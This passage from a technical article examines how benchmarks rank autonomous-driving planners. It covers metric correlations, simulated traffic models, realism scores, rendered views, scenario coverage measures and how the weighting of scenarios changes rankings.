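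A moving car usually keeps its speed and direction, and the recorded drives were mostly close to straight. The command also revealed part of the path the network had to predict, because Zhai's team derived it, as is usual, from where the human driver went over the next three seconds. Without the command, the network's error rose to 0.35 metres, still lower than VAD-Base's.

The blind network did collide more often, in 0.19% of samples against 0.14%, but that is a difference of only two or three samples in 4,819. The collision check was also crude. It divided the road into half-metre squares and counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions. A follow-up, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), confirmed that open-loop results on nuScenes depend mostly on the car's own motion.

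In the same year, Dauner and colleagues found that displacement error did not predict closed-loop driving performance in nuPlan either. The top open-loop method in the 2023 nuPlan competition drove poorly when the simulator carried out its plans. Cao and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 83 planners and again found almost no correlation between the two.

### Eight planners on two benchmarks

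NAVSIM also scores plans without letting the agent see their consequences, but it checks them for collisions and progress instead of measuring their distance from a human path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results to see whether this better predicts closed-loop driving, and found eight methods with both a NAVSIM score (PDMS) and a Bench2Drive driving score.

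| Planner | PDMS | Rank | Driving score | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.0 | 2 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.2 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.8 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.9 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.7 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 60.0 | 7 | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.8 | 8 | 0 |

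Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, summarises how well two orders agree. With n planners and a difference d between each planner's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical orders give a ρ of 1, opposite orders −1, and unrelated orders about 0. The last column adds up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. Only three of the 28 pairs of planners are in a different order in the two rankings.

Displacement error was a much worse predictor of driving score. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1, because smaller errors should go with higher scores. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven methods, but the figures in their table give −0.14. Both correlations are too weak to use for ranking planners. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

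The correlation of 0.90 is unlikely to be a coincidence (p = 0.002), but much of it comes from the three weakest planners, whose ranks do not change. Among the top five, ρ is 0.60. The result also depends on which version of DriveSuprim is included. Li and colleagues list another version with a PDMS of 89.9, which would lower the correlation to 0.86.

The table also calls for caution because the driving scores mostly come from single evaluations, and Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same model at about five points. A method's entries on the two benchmarks may differ in their image networks or training data, so the table compares design methods rather than identical pieces of software.

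Eight planners are also too few to show which open-loop formula is best. Wang and colleagues got the same 0.90 by multiplying only the subscores for collisions, staying on the road and progress, and again by adding only the last two. Progress alone gave 0.83. The collision subscore alone gave 0.45, probably because nearly all the planners avoid collisions in more than 98% of NAVSIM scenes.

Open-loop results may be more useful for comparing versions of one planner than for comparing different planners. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as the planners in one family grew larger, but this relationship did not hold between families.

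### Why SafeDrive fell

SafeDrive drops from third to fifth, the largest change in the table. It has the best subscores of the eight for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Wang and colleagues argue that it drops because the caution behind those subscores makes it too slow for CARLA, which penalises slow driving and timeouts.

Their data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive's progress subscore is 84.3, higher than those of the two planners that overtook it, VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8). Wang and colleagues also say they used driving scores from the Bench2Drive protocol. That protocol counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so a penalty for slow driving can't explain SafeDrive's low score.

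SafeDrive trails the two planners by 7 and 9 points, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't fully explain the gap either. SafeDrive may have adapted less well to CARLA's graphics, or its small errors may have accumulated over a longer drive. Bench2Drive also converts each plan into steering and pedal commands, which can add errors. The published scores don't show how much each cause contributed. Finding out would require running the same trained planner in the same scenes and changing one part of the simulator at a time.

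### Three kinds of traffic

In the nuPlan driving benchmark, researchers can replace the program that drives the surrounding cars while keeping the planner, map and starting scene the same. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, tests planners with replayed, rule-based and learned traffic.

The rule-based cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), whose formula for acceleration is

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

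Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed and a its maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how sharply acceleration falls as the car approaches v₀. The gap to the vehicle ahead is s, and the target gap is s*. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to half of s*, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes at a rate of at least 3a.

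The IDM formula controls only speed, and the cars steer along the centre of their lane. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that an IDM car can't react to vehicles in adjacent lanes. If the agent signals and edges over, a human driver in the next lane might leave room, but an IDM car doesn't react until the agent is directly in front of it.

Learned traffic agents imitate recorded drivers. One widely used model, SMART, works somewhat like a language model. It has a vocabulary of half-second movements and repeatedly predicts the next one for every road user. Because each prediction depends on what all the road users have just done, cars on any side of the agent can respond to it.

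### When learned traffic replaced the rules

Peng and colleagues built nuPlan-R by replacing nuPlan's IDM cars with a diffusion model, a network that refines random noise step by step into plausible movements. To save computing time, the model drives only the cars most likely to interact with the agent, selected by distance, relative speed and difference in heading. The other cars repeat their recorded movements.

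The table gives closed-loop scores for eight planners, each run with both kinds of traffic, on Test14-Hard, a set of unusual and difficult scenes. Ranks are in brackets. IDM also appears as a planner because the same formula can drive the agent's car.

| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | rules plus learning | 76.1 (1) | 67.4 (3) |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 75.2 (2) | 67.3 (4) |
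| Diffusion-Planner | learned | 68.8 (3) | 75.7 (1) |
| IDM | rules | 62.3 (4) | 57.5 (5) |
| PlanTF | learned | 60.3 (5) | 73.4 (2) |
| RasterModel | learned | 52.4 (6) | 51.1 (7) |
| UrbanDriver | learned | 49.1 (7) | 55.7 (6) |
| GC-PGP | learned | 42.8 (8) | 46.1 (8) |

PlanTF gained 13 points and moved from fifth to second, while the two PDM planners each lost about 8 and fell from the top places. Peng and colleagues conclude that learned planners improve in more realistic traffic, which is true of four of the five, but RasterModel's score fell slightly.

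On Test14-Random, which has more ordinary scenes, the scores moved in the same directions but the order of the eight planners did not change. PDM-Closed stayed first, with 90.6 to Diffusion-Planner's 88.5, but its lead shrank from 8 points with IDM traffic to 2.1.

PlanTF's second place on the hard scenes also depends on the metric. It scored zero in 20.6% of them, slightly more often than PDM-Closed (19.1%). It ranks higher because it averaged 92 points in the scenes where it scored above zero, while PDM-Closed averaged 83. A developer who mainly wants to avoid outright failures could prefer PDM-Closed.

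### Better measurement or a new bias

Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that the old traffic might favour planners built on IDM. PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid both use IDM to generate their candidate plans, so their losses in nuPlan-R could be due to the removal of an unfair advantage.

The human drivers' results are better evidence that the learned traffic is an improvement. Peng and colleagues replayed the recorded human path in simulated traffic, in place of a planner. On the hard scenes, the human path scored 68.8 with IDM traffic, lower than PDM-Closed, and 85.9 with learned traffic. The real drives were safe, so the IDM cars must have caused problems that the real cars did not. *CaRL* (2025) found a related effect. Planners trained by imitation did reasonably well among replayed cars, which were in their training data, but had difficulty adapting to IDM cars.

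However, nuPlan-R may have its own bias. Its traffic model and the learned planners both imitate recorded drivers, so they may behave in similar ways that make them easy for each other to predict. Diffusion-Planner, which came first on the hard scenes, is a diffusion model like the traffic model. Peng and colleagues also used it to drive the agent's car when they tested the traffic's realism, so they know the traffic behaves well around this planner in particular. A similar design can't be the whole explanation, though, because PlanTF is a different kind of network and gained almost twice as much.

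*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* suggests that part of the shift comes from scoring rules that reward closeness to the recorded human drive. In 150 Waymo scenes, the average difference between the paper's controller and the replayed human was 0.04 percentage points on 16 safety and traffic rules that do not depend on the recording. On two rules tied to the recording, the controller was 10.1 points worse. Such rules are a problem for scoring, but they explain little of the nuPlan-R result, because the replayed human gained 17 points on the hard scenes even though it matches the recording perfectly in either kind of traffic.

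Another check is whether the order stays the same under other traffic models. Hagedorn and colleagues put SMART traffic into nuPlan and, according to the same paper's summary, found that scores fell by different amounts for different planners. In nuPlan-R, most learned planners scored higher. Results from the two learned traffic models therefore conflict on whether IDM traffic makes these planners look too good or too bad.

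*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners in eight kinds of traffic. One planner had learned by self-play, in which copies of the same network drive every car during training. Another was a hybrid that uses PDM-Closed but switches to the self-play network when PDM-Closed finds no acceptable plan. The next table shows scores out of 100 for six of the eight kinds of traffic, on 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction. The aggressive and cautious traffic comes from one self-play network with different settings.

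| Planner | IDM | SMART | Self-play | Aggressive | Cautious | Replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 48.5 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 64.0 | 47.6 | 41.7 |
| Self-play | 46.7 | 48.5 | 59.5 | 58.4 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| SMART | 27.7 | 36.2 | 33.3 | 34.9 | 21.5 | 37.7 |
| PDM-Closed | 24.0 | 30.4 | 29.1 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| IDM | 15.1 | 15.7 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 12.4 | 12.1 |

The order is the same in every column, except that the self-play planner beats the hybrid by 0.2 points in self-play traffic. But the scores vary a lot. The self-play planner's range from 38.8 to 59.5, and variation that large would easily reorder planners as close together as those at the top of nuPlan.

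PDM-Closed gained 6 points in Distelzweig's simulator when SMART replaced IDM traffic, but lost 8 in nuPlan-R. The two tests differ in scenes, scoring and traffic, and Distelzweig's has no traffic lights. Even with these differences, the opposite results are a reason not to conclude from nuPlan-R that rule-based planners generally do worse among learned drivers.

The self-play planner caused almost no collisions when it drove among copies of itself. In IDM traffic, its collision rate was about ten times as high, and training for up to 100 billion simulated steps did not eliminate the difference. A developer who tested the planner only in the traffic it had trained with would have thought it nearly collision-free.

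So nuPlan-R probably corrects a real bias towards IDM planners, but its new ranking is not yet well established. The evidence for a planner's high rank is stronger if it stays ahead in several independently built kinds of traffic, including some it wasn't trained on.

### Scoring the traffic itself

Researchers who say that their simulated traffic is realistic need a way to measure its realism. Peng and colleagues compared distributions from simulated and recorded traffic. One measure was how often cars came within a given time of colliding, and on it their model matched the recordings much more closely than IDM did. The best-known public test of realism is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge.

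In the procedure described on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, an entrant's model receives one second of real traffic data and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for every car, pedestrian and cyclist in the scene. The evaluator records each road user's speed, acceleration and turning, its distance from others and from the edge of the road, and whether it collides, leaves the road or runs a red light. It then uses the 32 simulations to estimate how likely the real outcome was.

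Suppose a real car was travelling at 30 km/h. The evaluator sorts the simulated speeds into bins. If a quarter of them fall into the same bin as 30 km/h, the real speed gets a likelihood of 0.25. Averaging over time and road users gives one value for each feature, and a weighted mean of these values gives the final score.

Waymo also requires entrants to keep the model of the self-driving car separate from the model of everyone else. In principle, a developer could then swap in a new planner without changing the traffic model, which is necessary for ranking planners.

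Cornelisse tested this score in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. On scenes without labelling errors, 32 simulated futures that exactly copied the real outcome scored 0.82, and random driving scored 0.45. Adding one false collision to each of the 32 copied futures lowered their score to 0.57. Adding false collisions at every moment of only one future barely changed the score, because it only records whether a road user collided at least once in that future.

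The score also doesn't depend on when things happen. Waymo's page describes a separate estimate for each time step, but Cornelisse traced the code and found that it pools all the steps. A car that accelerates hard at the start can therefore match one that does so at the end. At a junction, the timing could determine whether another driver has to brake.

Errors in the data cause a larger problem. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Because the scenes show ordinary driving, almost all of these must be labelling mistakes. Collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score. A model that reproduced the human paths exactly, except that it never collided or left the road, scored only 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

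That example matters less for traffic than for planners. A planner has to cope with other people's mistakes, so simulated traffic in which nobody makes any would be a poor test. But copying labelling errors doesn't reproduce the mistakes people really make, so the problem remains.

A bigger weakness for ranking planners is that traffic models with similar realism scores can behave very differently. Distelzweig and colleagues scored their traffic models with the 2024 version of the Waymo metric. On the interactive scenes, SMART got 0.74, while IDM and the aggressive self-play traffic both got 0.67. Yet the planner PDM-Closed scored 24.0 among the IDM cars and 34.0 among the aggressive ones. The metric compares simulated traffic with what happened around one recorded drive, so it can't measure how people would have reacted if the self-driving car had done something else.

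### Two short plans in place of a long drive

All these traffic experiments used planners that read the positions of other cars directly. NAVSIM's second version tests camera-based planners with pseudo-simulation. The agent plans once from a real recording and then again from images rendered in advance.

The final score is s₁ × s₂, where s₁ is the score of the first plan and s₂ is a weighted average of the scores from the artificial views. A view at distance r from the end of the agent's first plan gets a weight proportional to

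w = exp(−r² / 2σ²)

Cao and colleagues set σ² to 0.1. If distances are in metres, a view at the end of the plan has a weight of 1, a view half a metre to the side has 0.29, and a view one metre to the side has less than 0.01. After scaling, the view at the end of the plan counts for about 63% of s₂, and the views half a metre to either side count for about 18% each.

The views are five metres apart along the road, so this weighting in effect selects the nearest row. An agent that stops two metres short of a row has to continue from views two metres ahead of its position.

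To test pseudo-simulation, Cao and colleagues compared its scores with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. The linear correlation was 0.89 with both stages and 0.83 with only one. Pseudo-simulation needed an average of 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for the closed-loop run.

The second stage also separated planners that had scored alike in the first. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, the camera-based planners LTF and NavFormer both had a collision subscore of 96.2 in the first stage. In the second, LTF fell to 77.7 and NavFormer to 85.7. A network given only the car's own motion, much like Zhai's, beat a car that holds its speed and direction by 93.2 to 88.8 in the first stage, but lost by 77.2 to 83.2 in the second. The second-stage views therefore expose some of the weakness that open-loop tests had missed.

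The correlation of 0.89 has limits as evidence. The 83 planners are variants of only five designs, including very simple ones that hold a constant speed or acceleration, and this wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. None of the planners used camera images. Both the closed-loop runs and the pseudo-simulation used IDM traffic, so any bias from this traffic is probably in both sets of scores.

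Pseudo-simulation leaves out many of the situations that a bad plan leads to. Cao and colleagues took the motion history for each view from human driving and kept it within 1 m/s of the recorded driver's speed, so an agent that speeds up too much in its first plan still starts its second at roughly that driver's speed. They also removed starting points that were off the road, in a collision or on the wrong side of the road, so the test can't show whether an agent recovers from a serious mistake. The test ends after the second plan, so errors can accumulate over only two steps.

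### Images from places no camera went

The artificial views come from neural rendering, which builds a three-dimensional model of a scene from recordings. Cao and colleagues use Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged, coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes, colours and transparency until images of the cloud match the recorded photographs. It can then render the scene from new positions. Each moving vehicle has its own group of blobs, so the simulator can move it separately.

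Some simulators do this during a closed-loop run. *HUGSIM* (2024) renders images in real time as the agent drives. In *GSAVS* (Wilson, 2024), every vehicle and the whole environment consist of such blobs. *Cam2Sim* (2026) combines the two approaches by rebuilding a recorded street in CARLA, which handles the roads and parked cars, and using Gaussian splatting for the camera images.

A planner that drives well could still score badly in such a test if the images are poor. Cao and colleagues checked for this with LTF, a planner trained only on real images.

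| Images | Position | Recognition of road and vehicles | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | recorded | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered | recorded | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered | shifted | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Recognition here means how well the areas LTF marks as road, pavement or vehicle overlap with the true ones. Switching to rendered images made recognition clearly worse but lowered EPDMS by only 1.3 points. Moving the car lowered it by another 16.8 points, although recognition hardly changed. Cao and colleagues conclude that LTF struggled mainly with the unfamiliar position, which is what the test is meant to measure.

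The conclusion is reasonable for LTF, but a ranking is reliable only if rendering affects all planners about equally. A planner that relies on fine detail, such as a distant brake light, might lose much more than 1.3 points. No real photographs exist for the shifted positions, so the experiment can't show how LTF would have done there with perfect images.

Rendering also limits which scenes a test can use. Each scene took one to two hours to reconstruct, and Cao and colleagues discarded the poor reconstructions. They also excluded recordings with water droplets on the lens or strong flare, so the test gives little evidence of how planners perform when the camera image is poor.

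## Which situations a test set covers

Every test set lacks some situations. Cao and colleagues' test, for example, has no wet-lens recordings. Which situations are missing can change which of two agents ranks higher.

Whether a gap in the test set matters depends on the conditions the developer designed the agent for, including roads, weather, times of day and traffic. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. For example, tests at pedestrian crossings are necessary for a city taxi but not for a motorway system. A vehicle can also end up outside its design domain, for example in a sudden storm. It has to stay safe there too, as de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) point out in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*.

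*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) divides scenarios by level of detail into functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a walking speed between 1 and 3 m/s, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it. One logical scenario contains a practically unlimited number of concrete ones, so a test set is always a sample, and its contents depend on which situations the testers explored.

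### Where scenarios come from

Some test scenarios come from accident research. Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* that CARLA's scenarios come from a typology of pre-crash situations compiled by the US road safety agency NHTSA. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) use a list of 95 types of conflict, such as turning across another car's path, from SHRP2, a US study that recorded human drivers in instrumented cars. Lists like these cover situations that hurt people, but they describe how humans crash and may miss situations where software fails and a human wouldn't.

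Recorded driving is realistic in detail but includes few emergencies. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* that deliberately recording a car braking for a child would be dangerous and unethical. Recordings can also lack ordinary manoeuvres. When they searched nuPlan's lane-change scenarios for ones that were difficult for the planner PDM-Closed, they found none in which the route required a lane change.

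Experts can design the missing situations. Hallgarten and colleagues added traffic cones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians to nuPlan scenes to create interPlan, a set of 80 scenarios. Designing scenarios by hand is slow and misses whatever the designers don't think of. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) developed a protocol for testing pedestrian detectors by asking a language model to suggest risky conditions and then reviewing its list. A test can also lack a situation that its designers considered. One of the model's suggestions, conflicts at pedestrian crossings, was left out because simple image measurements couldn't identify it reliably.

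A search program can instead run an agent many times and adjust the scenario until the agent fails. Hodge and colleagues describe the weaknesses of the common methods. Random sampling works poorly with many parameters and doesn't target rare cases, evolutionary search needs a lot of configuration, and reinforcement learning can need millions of rounds of training. All of them can also miss failures in scenarios they never reach.

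Generative models are the newest source of scenarios. Hodge and colleagues use one language model to write scenarios and another to criticise them, and the simulator's results guide the next attempt. Such a system can combine conditions in ways that no recording does, but the scenario may be impossible or differ from what the tester requested.

### Counting what a set contains

Distance driven is a poor measure of coverage because it has no upper limit. *Coverage Metrics* follows an earlier proposal that a useful measure should be a percentage and that testers should be able to reach 100% in practice. Dividing up the situations makes this possible. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the PEGASUS project used logical scenarios to break a continuous test space into manageable parts.

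The first measure that de Gelder's team proposes counts combinations of categories and tags. A category is a type of scenario, such as another vehicle cutting in, and a tag is a relevant detail, such as the presence of a truck:

tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and the sum runs over every combination of tag and category. The tester chooses n, the number of examples each combination needs. Because of the minimum, extra examples of one combination can't make up for the absence of another.

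One study measured coverage on highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed over German motorways. It treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories. Pairing each category with each of 18 tags gave 180 combinations. Coverage was 100% for n = 10, meaning that every combination had at least ten examples.

For n = 100, the counts give a coverage of about 97%. Nine combinations fall short, and eight of these belong to the only two categories in which the ego vehicle changes lanes. Those two categories contain 1.3% of the scenarios. A test set drawn in proportion from this collection would therefore provide very little evidence of how well an agent changes lanes, despite the high coverage.

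The second measure checks whether the categories account for everything in the recordings:

time coverage(n) = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of recorded moments)

M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at moment t. For n = 1, the coverage measure is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75% in highD.

The other two measures concern the surrounding road users. Actor coverage is the share of relevant road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. The time-based version takes the share of each road user's relevant time that a scenario accounts for, and averages it across road users. Actor coverage was 100% for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It was lower within 15 metres, because in a traffic jam that distance can include a second vehicle, ahead of the one the ego vehicle is following.

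Testers can also divide numerical ranges into bins. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this for five scenario parameters and reports 100% coverage of the approach angle, with tests in all eight bins. If every parameter had eight bins, eight well-chosen tests could fill every bin of every parameter. But there would be 8⁵, or 32,768, combinations, and even covering every pair of values would take at least 64 tests. Pairs matter because an agent may cope with a fast pedestrian and with one it detects late, but not with one that is both fast and detected late. The paper's overall index therefore also gives weight to combinations.

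### Why 100% coverage can leave most of the road out

In the highD experiment, adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead raised time coverage from 75% to 100% without any new data. Two categories, "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway", would also have given 100%, but a tester would have learned almost nothing from them. The figure also rises when software wrongly detects scenarios.

Time coverage measures how well a list of categories describes a dataset, but not whether the dataset represents the roads. highD contains only cars and trucks on motorways, so its time coverage can reach 100% even though it has no pedestrians or junctions. Tag coverage could reveal this gap if the tags came from the design domain of a city taxi, but the vehicle tags in the experiment were "car" and "truck", the two types in highD.

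Data can also miss details of a situation they seem to cover, which De Gelder's team calls a lack of completeness. For example, a recording of a car cutting in may miss a motorcycle beside it, but the scene still counts as a cut-in. The team leaves measuring completeness to future work.

A coverage percentage can't include situations that nobody has listed. The safety standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Hodge and colleagues point out that the standard requires developers to look for unknown hazards as well as test the known ones.

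Even with a good list, somebody has to find each situation in the recordings. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene, according to Yildiz and colleagues. They used a large vision-language model to label 80,000 scenes from the self-driving company Nuro, then trained a small network, SCOUT, to reproduce the labels from data that the car's software had already computed. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model. It had an average F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases, and its maximum is 1. SCOUT is accurate enough to find large gaps, but a person should probably check the rare categories, where a few wrong labels could make an empty category look covered.

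### What testers request and what they get

With generative simulators, a test may not contain the situation that the tester asked for. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore separate requested, realised and valid coverage. If a tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets daytime traffic without pedestrians, the request hasn't covered anything. Their measure of valid coverage is

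valid coverage = requested conditions with valid evidence / all requested conditions

Evidence is valid if the event is plausible, isn't a duplicate and doesn't result from a fault in the simulator.

Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images as the agent drives, and 304 produced complete runs. The planner VAD completed 162 of its 180 runs, and UniAD completed 142 of its 180. In one group of 15 requests, UniAD never returned a plan. They treat this as a failure in the software pipeline, not as evidence about UniAD's driving.

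They don't rank the two planners, but the missing runs would complicate any ranking. Averaging only the complete runs would compare the planners on different scenarios. Scoring the missing runs as zero could penalise UniAD for a fault in someone else's software. The cleanest comparison would use only the requests that both planners completed, though this would leave out some situations.

Events that look dangerous can also be simulation artefacts, as were 690 of 1,219 such events from another simulator, TeraSim. Cui and colleagues give the example of an emergency stop caused by a disconnected road on the map. When they picked 100 events to cover as many tags as possible, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. Their own selection method found 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with nearly the same coverage. The comparison favours their method, which directly penalises likely artefacts,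 but it shows that a test set with broad coverage can be mostly artefacts.

There is also a trade-off between variety and difficulty. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compares simulated pedestrians that walk at random with ones that plan how to get in a car's way. With few pedestrians on the road, the ones that planned produced more close but avoidable conflicts and covered fewer situations, because the simulation stopped each test at the first conflict and left less time for other situations to arise.

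### How the mix decides the winner

The invented agents A and B earlier changed places when the share of left turns rose. Testers can also calculate the share at which the order flips. Suppose agent A now succeeds in 98% of car-following scenarios and 60% of left turns, while agent B succeeds in 92% and 80%. Let q be the share of left turns in the test. The overall success rates are

A = 0.98 − 0.38q

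B = 0.92 − 0.12q

The two agents are level when 0.06 = 0.26q, so the order flips at about 23%.

| Share of left turns | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.2% | 90.8% | A |
| 23% | 89.2% | 89.2% | level |
| 50% | 79.0% | 86.0% | B |

In general, A and B tie when the share of left turns equals A's lead in car-following divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead in left turns. A benchmark could include this turning point for each pair of neighbouring agents in the ranking. If it were 23%, a developer whose cars make left turns in 5% of situations could rely on A's lead, but one whose share is close to 23% could not. If A led in both categories, it would rank ahead of B under any weights.

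### Exposure, severity or equal weights

Weighting each situation by how often the agent will meet it on the road gives an estimate of how often the agent will succeed there, which is what most people would take a success rate to mean. But rare situations then have almost no effect on the score, even if failures in them kill people.

Weighting failures by severity can correct for this. With left turns at 10%, B becomes the better choice if a failed left turn does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a failure in car-following. Developers rarely know such a ratio precisely, but they may be confident that it is well above or below 2.7.

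Even equal weights involve a choice, because they depend on how finely the list of scenario types is divided. Bench2Drive in effect uses equal weights by giving every type the same number of routes. With one category for following and one for left turns, B wins. The highD experiment divides following into four categories: the vehicle ahead cruises, it accelerates, it slows down, or the ego vehicle catches up with it. If A and B kept their success rates for following in all four, left turns would make up a fifth of the test and A would win by 90.4% to 89.6%.

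Hüger combines several considerations. The weight of a risky condition is proportional to

severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Overreliance is the danger that good average results make people trust the system too much in a particular condition. Detectability is lower when the condition is harder for the system. Hüger used the weights to choose 200 of 1,000 street images for testing a pedestrian detector. The detector missed a pedestrian in a risky condition in 98.5% of the chosen images, compared with 34.0% of a random sample.

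Much of this difference comes from the definition. Only images in a risky category could count, and 634 of the 1,000 were in none, so a typical random sample couldn't get much above 37%. The detector missed a smaller share of the pedestrians in the chosen images (87.3% against 95.5%), probably because several categories relied on the detector's own output. An image in which it detected nobody couldn't count as showing a small pedestrian or a crowd.

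Hüger warns that the 98.5% is not an unbiased measure of performance. Weights like these are better for deciding what to inspect first than for ranking. The other half of the protocol, which requires testers to state alongside the result which categories have too little evidence, is more useful for ranking. Only two of the 1,000 images showed night scenes, so no average from this set can support a claim about driving at night.

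### Planners that changed places

Hallgarten and colleagues began with Val14, a standard nuPlan test set on which PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100. They examined the 51 scenarios where the planner scored below 60, to see whether these were the hard cases. In 20, the simulation was at fault, for example because it started the car off the road. In another eight, the simulated traffic behaved unsafely. In 13, the planner made basic errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line. In the remaining ten, the car collided with pedestrians or merging traffic, which the researchers largely attribute to simulated road users that couldn't react properly.

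They then ran eight planners on interPlan without any further training.

| Planner | Val14 | Rank | interPlan | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 1 | 42 | 1 |
| IDM | 77 | 2 | 31 | 2= |
| GameFormer | 75 | 3= | 11 | 6 |
| IDM+MOBIL | 75 | 3= | 31 | 2= |
| DTPP | 73 | 5 | 25 | 4= |
| GC-PGP | 55 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| PDM-Open | 54 | 7 | 25 | 4= |
| UrbanDriver | 50 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

GameFormer fell from joint third to sixth, and PDM-Open rose from seventh to joint fourth. Better planners have appeared since 2024, but the comparison still shows how much a standard test set can miss.

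The interPlan ranking also depends on its mix of scenarios. Thirty of the 80 scenarios require lane changes. PDM-Closed and IDM can't change lanes and never reached the required lane, yet both scored about 61 or 62 in these scenarios because they drove safely in the lane they were in. IDM+MOBIL reached the required lane in 52% of them. Without the lane-change scenarios, IDM would drop from joint second to fifth and PDM-Open would move up to second. Adding a situation to a test therefore doesn't guarantee that the ranking rewards agents for handling it.

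Atasever and colleagues compared eight planners in CARLA using the version 2.1 formula, first on 17 types of short traffic scenario and then on complete routes from four older sets.

| Planner | Scenarios | Rank | Routes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 55.9 | 1 | 53.6 | 4 |
| PDM-Lite | 53.1 | 2 | 72.0 | 3 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 53.0 | 3 | 75.1 | 1 |
| CaRL | 42.8 | 4 | 74.4 | 2 |
| MTR+MPC | 30.4 | 5 | 20.4 | 8 |
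| Diffusion-Planner | 29.8 | 6 | 27.6 | 5 |
| InterFuser | 25.5 | 7 | 25.4 | 6 |
| TCP | 14.7 | 8 | 21.9 | 7 |

TransFuser++ fell from first to fourth, CaRL rose from fourth to second, and MTR+MPC fell from fifth to last. The situations explain only part of these changes, because errors have more time to accumulate on a long route. The three planners that overtook TransFuser++ also read the simulator's internal data, while TransFuser++ must rely on sensors.

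TransFuser++ scored only 2.5 on the Longest6 routes, which lowered its average sharply. It completed just 4.6% of the distance there, but 89% of similarly long routes in another set, so the low score looks more like the result of a technical fault or a recurring blockage than of generally poor driving. Without Longest6, its average would be 70.6, but it would still rank fourth.

The scores for single scenario types vary even more. Diffusion-Planner, sixth overall, came first in the scenario with a hazard at the side of the lane, scoring 92.0 against 8.2 for PDM-Lite. Some of these figures probably come from very few routes, because four planners scored exactly 14.6 in the scenario where another vehicle runs a red light.

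### Changing one thing at a time

These comparisons change many things at once. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids this with 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario. The other has the same road, traffic and starting positions, but makes one unfamiliar change, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or putting a traffic cone in the next lane, where it should make no difference. The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes.

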